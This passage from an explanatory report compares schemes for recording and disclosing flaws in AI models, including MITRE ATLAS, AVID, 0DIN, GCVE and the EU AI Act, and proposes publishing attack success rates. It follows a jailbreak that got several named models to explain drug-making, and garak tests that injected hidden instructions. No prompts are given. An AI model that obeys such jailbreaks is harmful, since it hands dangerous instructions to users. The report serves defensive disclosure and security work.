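MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, whereas CWE classifies the mistakes of people who build products. Jailbreaking a language model, for example, is technique AML.T0054. ATLAS also includes case studies, such as the attack on Proofpoint. A security team can go through the techniques and check whether its monitoring would detect each one.

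Owners can't learn much about their own systems from either catalogue. A shop owner who reads CWE-1039 learns that attackers can fool detectors, but not whether a particular shirt fools the shop's detector or would still fool the next version. Both catalogues already cover jailbreaks, so the drug jailbreak would add nothing to either. Their entries would stay the same even if OpenAI blocked the attack and Google didn't.

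### Registries of particular flaws

AVID comes closer to what an owner needs because its records name models. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs it. Anyone can submit a report of a single occurrence of a failure, with a description, the affected models, any test results, references and a date. AVID records recurring failures separately, as vulnerabilities.

The AVID database is active. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a relaunch that added 277 reports, along with a tool that drafts a report from a single URL. In AVID's *Database*, report numbers for 2026 had reached 709 by mid-March. The first 58 of these reproduce CVE records, mostly for ordinary flaws in AI software. Hundreds of others are results from garak, a program that runs standard attacks on language models.

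The number of AVID reports for a model is a poor measure of how weak it is. Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B has 88 reports from garak, one for each test the program ran. GPT-4.1 could have far fewer because nobody ran garak on it and sent in the results. AVID has avoided the CVE Program's difficulty over counting by giving each test its own number, but a buyer who compared totals would be comparing how much testing people had done.

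AVID has also paused publishing new vulnerability entries because, as Majumdar explains, the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Its 39 older entries range from the Proofpoint attack and a physical attack on a face recognition system to airliner crashes linked to automated flight controls and a security robot that fell into a fountain. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* also counts demographic bias and poor training data as vulnerabilities, which is much broader than any definition a CNA could use.

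The relaunch also narrowed AVID's scope to general-purpose AI, such as language models and the applications built on them, so the printed shirt would no longer qualify. Majumdar hopes development teams will make AVID records part of their normal work, but gives no figures on how many do.

0DIN, the company that pays for jailbreaks, takes the opposite view to NVIDIA about where flaws belong. To be eligible under its terms, a model flaw must be in the model itself and not in the software around it, though flaws in applications have their own category. Almost anyone can submit a flaw, except people who work for Mozilla or the supplier. The flaw must be new and affect the latest generation of a commonly used model. Once 0DIN has a contract with the finder, it tries to send the supplier an overview, and the supplier can then ask for the full report.

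Besides the summary, models and scores, a public record includes the type of protection that failed and a severity rating. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 790 hidden ones. Since May 2026, the company has released the public records as a weekly dataset. A small subset of the dataset includes the full prompts and patterns for detecting them (Thal, 2026, *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*). 0DIN intends its records for researchers, defenders, suppliers and journalists.

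Many of the hidden reports may stay hidden for a long time. 0DIN gives suppliers up to 120 days to deal with a flaw in an application before it publishes the details. It sets no deadline for flaws in models, and publishes the details only once it decides that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models". A model flaw that nobody mitigates could therefore remain secret indefinitely.

The record of the drug jailbreak fits this pattern. AVID dates it to 19 February 2026, by which time Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released newer models than the ones in the record, so few people choosing a chatbot that month would have learned anything useful about the current versions. The record would have been more useful to a company running its own copy of Meta's LLaMa 3.3, which scored 73, because nobody else was going to update that copy.

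The AI Incident Database records harms and near misses rather than flaws. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. An entry gives the date, what happened, and the alleged developer, deployer and victims. The database had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025, and Stanford University's *AI Index* has used it for annual totals. The database would have no entry for the drug jailbreak until somebody used it and the consequences became known. Even then, the news reports might omit the model or wording the person used.

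### Numbers from GCVE

GCVE is a vulnerability numbering scheme that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, started in 2025. Each participating organisation issues IDs under its own authority number, and no central body enforces a common policy. CVE IDs automatically have a counterpart under authority number 0, so the GitLab flaw CVE-2026-96893 is also GCVE-0-2026-96893.

GCVE could therefore include flaws in models. An authority that considered jailbreaks to be vulnerabilities could number them without first persuading the CVE Program. It would still need a way to identify the affected models. GCVE (2026) already has suitable fields in an optional extension designed for labelling vulnerability records that AI helped to write. The fields cover the AI model's name, version, provider and an identifier such as a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file.

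A similar extension could list the models that have a flaw, with a digest for each model file. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so the owner of a file could check for an exact match even if somebody had renamed it. This would work for the YOLO v2 file in the shop's camera, if the owner could get at it. It wouldn't work for a compressed or fine-tuned copy, because any change to the contents changes the digest. It also wouldn't help the owner of a hosted chatbot, who has no file to check.

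A separate GCVE number would not usually trigger a patching deadline, which could be an advantage for a flaw that has no fix. People could look up and discuss the flaw without anyone having to write an exception to a deadline.

The lack of a common policy is more worrying. One authority might give the drug jailbreak a single number, another might give each of the 19 models its own, and a third might number every wording. That would bring back the inconsistent naming that the CVE list was meant to end. Authorities that wanted to number model flaws would need to agree on a counting rule, a problem the CVE Program has not solved either.

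### Government channels

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Existing ISACs are membership organisations through which companies, usually in one industry, warn each other about attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office.

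Progress has been slow. In February, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) described the centre as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", with no known completion date. IT-ISAC, the IT industry's own centre, had already argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing organisations should do the work. In November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was missing from a new White House group on AI. Experts thought its absence could make it harder for the group to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

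A working AI-ISAC could be quite useful in responding to the drug jailbreak. Suppliers could share the full prompt in confidence, and companies that run chatbots could learn what to look for in their logs. Non-members would probably hear nothing about it.

The US government has moved faster on flaws that AI finds in ordinary software than on flaws in models. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for these software flaws, grew out of an executive order of 2 June 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* presents it as a way for government and industry to manage the growing number of such flaws. According to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, it works within VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating disclosure. CERT/CC also uses VINCE, so in principle VINCE could handle reports about models too, but Gold Eagle isn't intended for them.

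Congress considered a more direct solution in 2024. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced that May, would have directed NIST and CISA to adapt the NVD and the CVE Program to AI vulnerabilities as far as practicable. The bill defined these vulnerabilities to include evasion attacks, so the case for assigning a CVE ID to the printed shirt would have been much stronger. It would also have created a database for voluntary reports of AI incidents. In September the House science committee approved a narrower bill on the NVD. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

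The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Since August 2025, suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report these incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to report them to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The rules for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, after an amendment that The National Law Review covered in July 2026.

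This duty arises once harm has occurred, as does an entry in the AI Incident Database. If a researcher shows that three companies' models will explain how to make a drug, that is not a serious incident. If somebody followed the instructions and died, the supplier might have to report it, because the Act also covers harm that a system leads to indirectly. The report would go to officials, who could investigate and demand changes, but customers might never see it.

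### Publishing how hard a model is to attack

All these records list a weakness as either present or absent in a model. An alternative is to accept that some attack will work on almost any model and publish how hard such an attack is to find.

Safe ratings are a useful precedent. Every safe is vulnerable to somebody with enough time, so the American testing company UL rates safes by how long they withstand experts with specified tools. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of actual work. Buyers can compare ratings, and insurers can require one.

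The equivalent for a model would be the attack success rate for a particular version, on a particular date, under a stated attack budget. A supplier might report that attackers with 100 adaptive attempts per scenario succeeded in 12 of 200 scenarios, or 6 per cent. A contract could then set a maximum rate, which a supplier can meet, instead of forbidding open IDs, a term that the supplier of almost any model would breach.

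Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), which tested 15 models, proposes publishing success rates for each family of attack strategies with every release. It also suggests holding back a deployment if a model gets worse at resisting the leading kinds of attack. Some suppliers already publish such success rates in system cards, but not in a common form.

The rate at which a mitigation blocks an attack can describe it better than the word "fixed". After the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of tests, according to F5 (2026), a network security company. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flags some legitimate requests. The blocking rate is more informative than CERT/CC's statement that OpenAI had "mitigated" the earlier jailbreak of ChatGPT, but it covers only one technique, and attackers could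 use others.

Small differences between rates may mean nothing. Suppose the next version of the model with the 6 per cent rate fails in 7 of 200 new scenarios, or 3.5 per cent. It looks nearly twice as robust. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.035 × 0.965/200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The improvement of 2.5 points is barely larger than that, so it could easily be luck. The supplier would need about 580 scenarios per version before a difference of this size reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Testing both versions on the same scenarios would reduce the number.

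The choice of judge can matter even more. AVID (2026) describes a test in which garak attacked Essential AI's model rnj-1-instruct with instructions hidden in other text. One automated judge checked for toxic language and passed the model in 183 of 256 cases (71.5 per cent). Another checked for trigger words and passed it in only 51 (19.9 per cent). A supplier could truthfully publish either figure, so a comparison between suppliers is fair only if they use the same judge as well as the same budget.

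They would also need to use the same attacker, preferably one that none of them controls, since a weak attacker can make a model look perfect, as the tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed. When attackers improve, somebody has to test the old versions of the models again. Otherwise a 2025 model with a rate of 2 per cent would look safer than a 2026 model with a rate of 4 per cent, even if the newer model had faced much stronger attacks.

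### The drug jailbreak in each scheme

The table tracks the jailbreak that scored 91 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, on the assumption that nobody has been harmed yet.

| Scheme | What it would record | Who would learn of it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE and ATLAS | Nothing new | Nobody | Consult the existing entries on jailbreaks |
| AVID | The attack, the models and their scores | Anyone who looks | Avoid or retest those models |
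| 0DIN | The same, with the full prompt for customers | Suppliers and customers first, the public after mitigation | Train against the attack or filter it |
| AI Incident Database | Nothing yet | Nobody | Nothing |
| GCVE | One or more IDs, if an authority chose to assign them | Users of GCVE's data | Refer to the flaw by number |
| AI-ISAC, if it opens | Probably a confidential warning | Members | Watch for the attack |
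| EU AI Act report | Nothing yet | Nobody | Nothing |
| Published success rates | Three rates for jailbreaks in general | Buyers | Choose between the models |

AVID's record would give people a shared name for the attack and show that it works on all three suppliers' models, while published rates would show which of the three is hardest to jailbreak by any method. Neither would help a company that bought a customer-service chatbot without knowing which model it uses. The chatbot's supplier would first have to name the model and version, as Dahua did with its cameras and their firmware dates.
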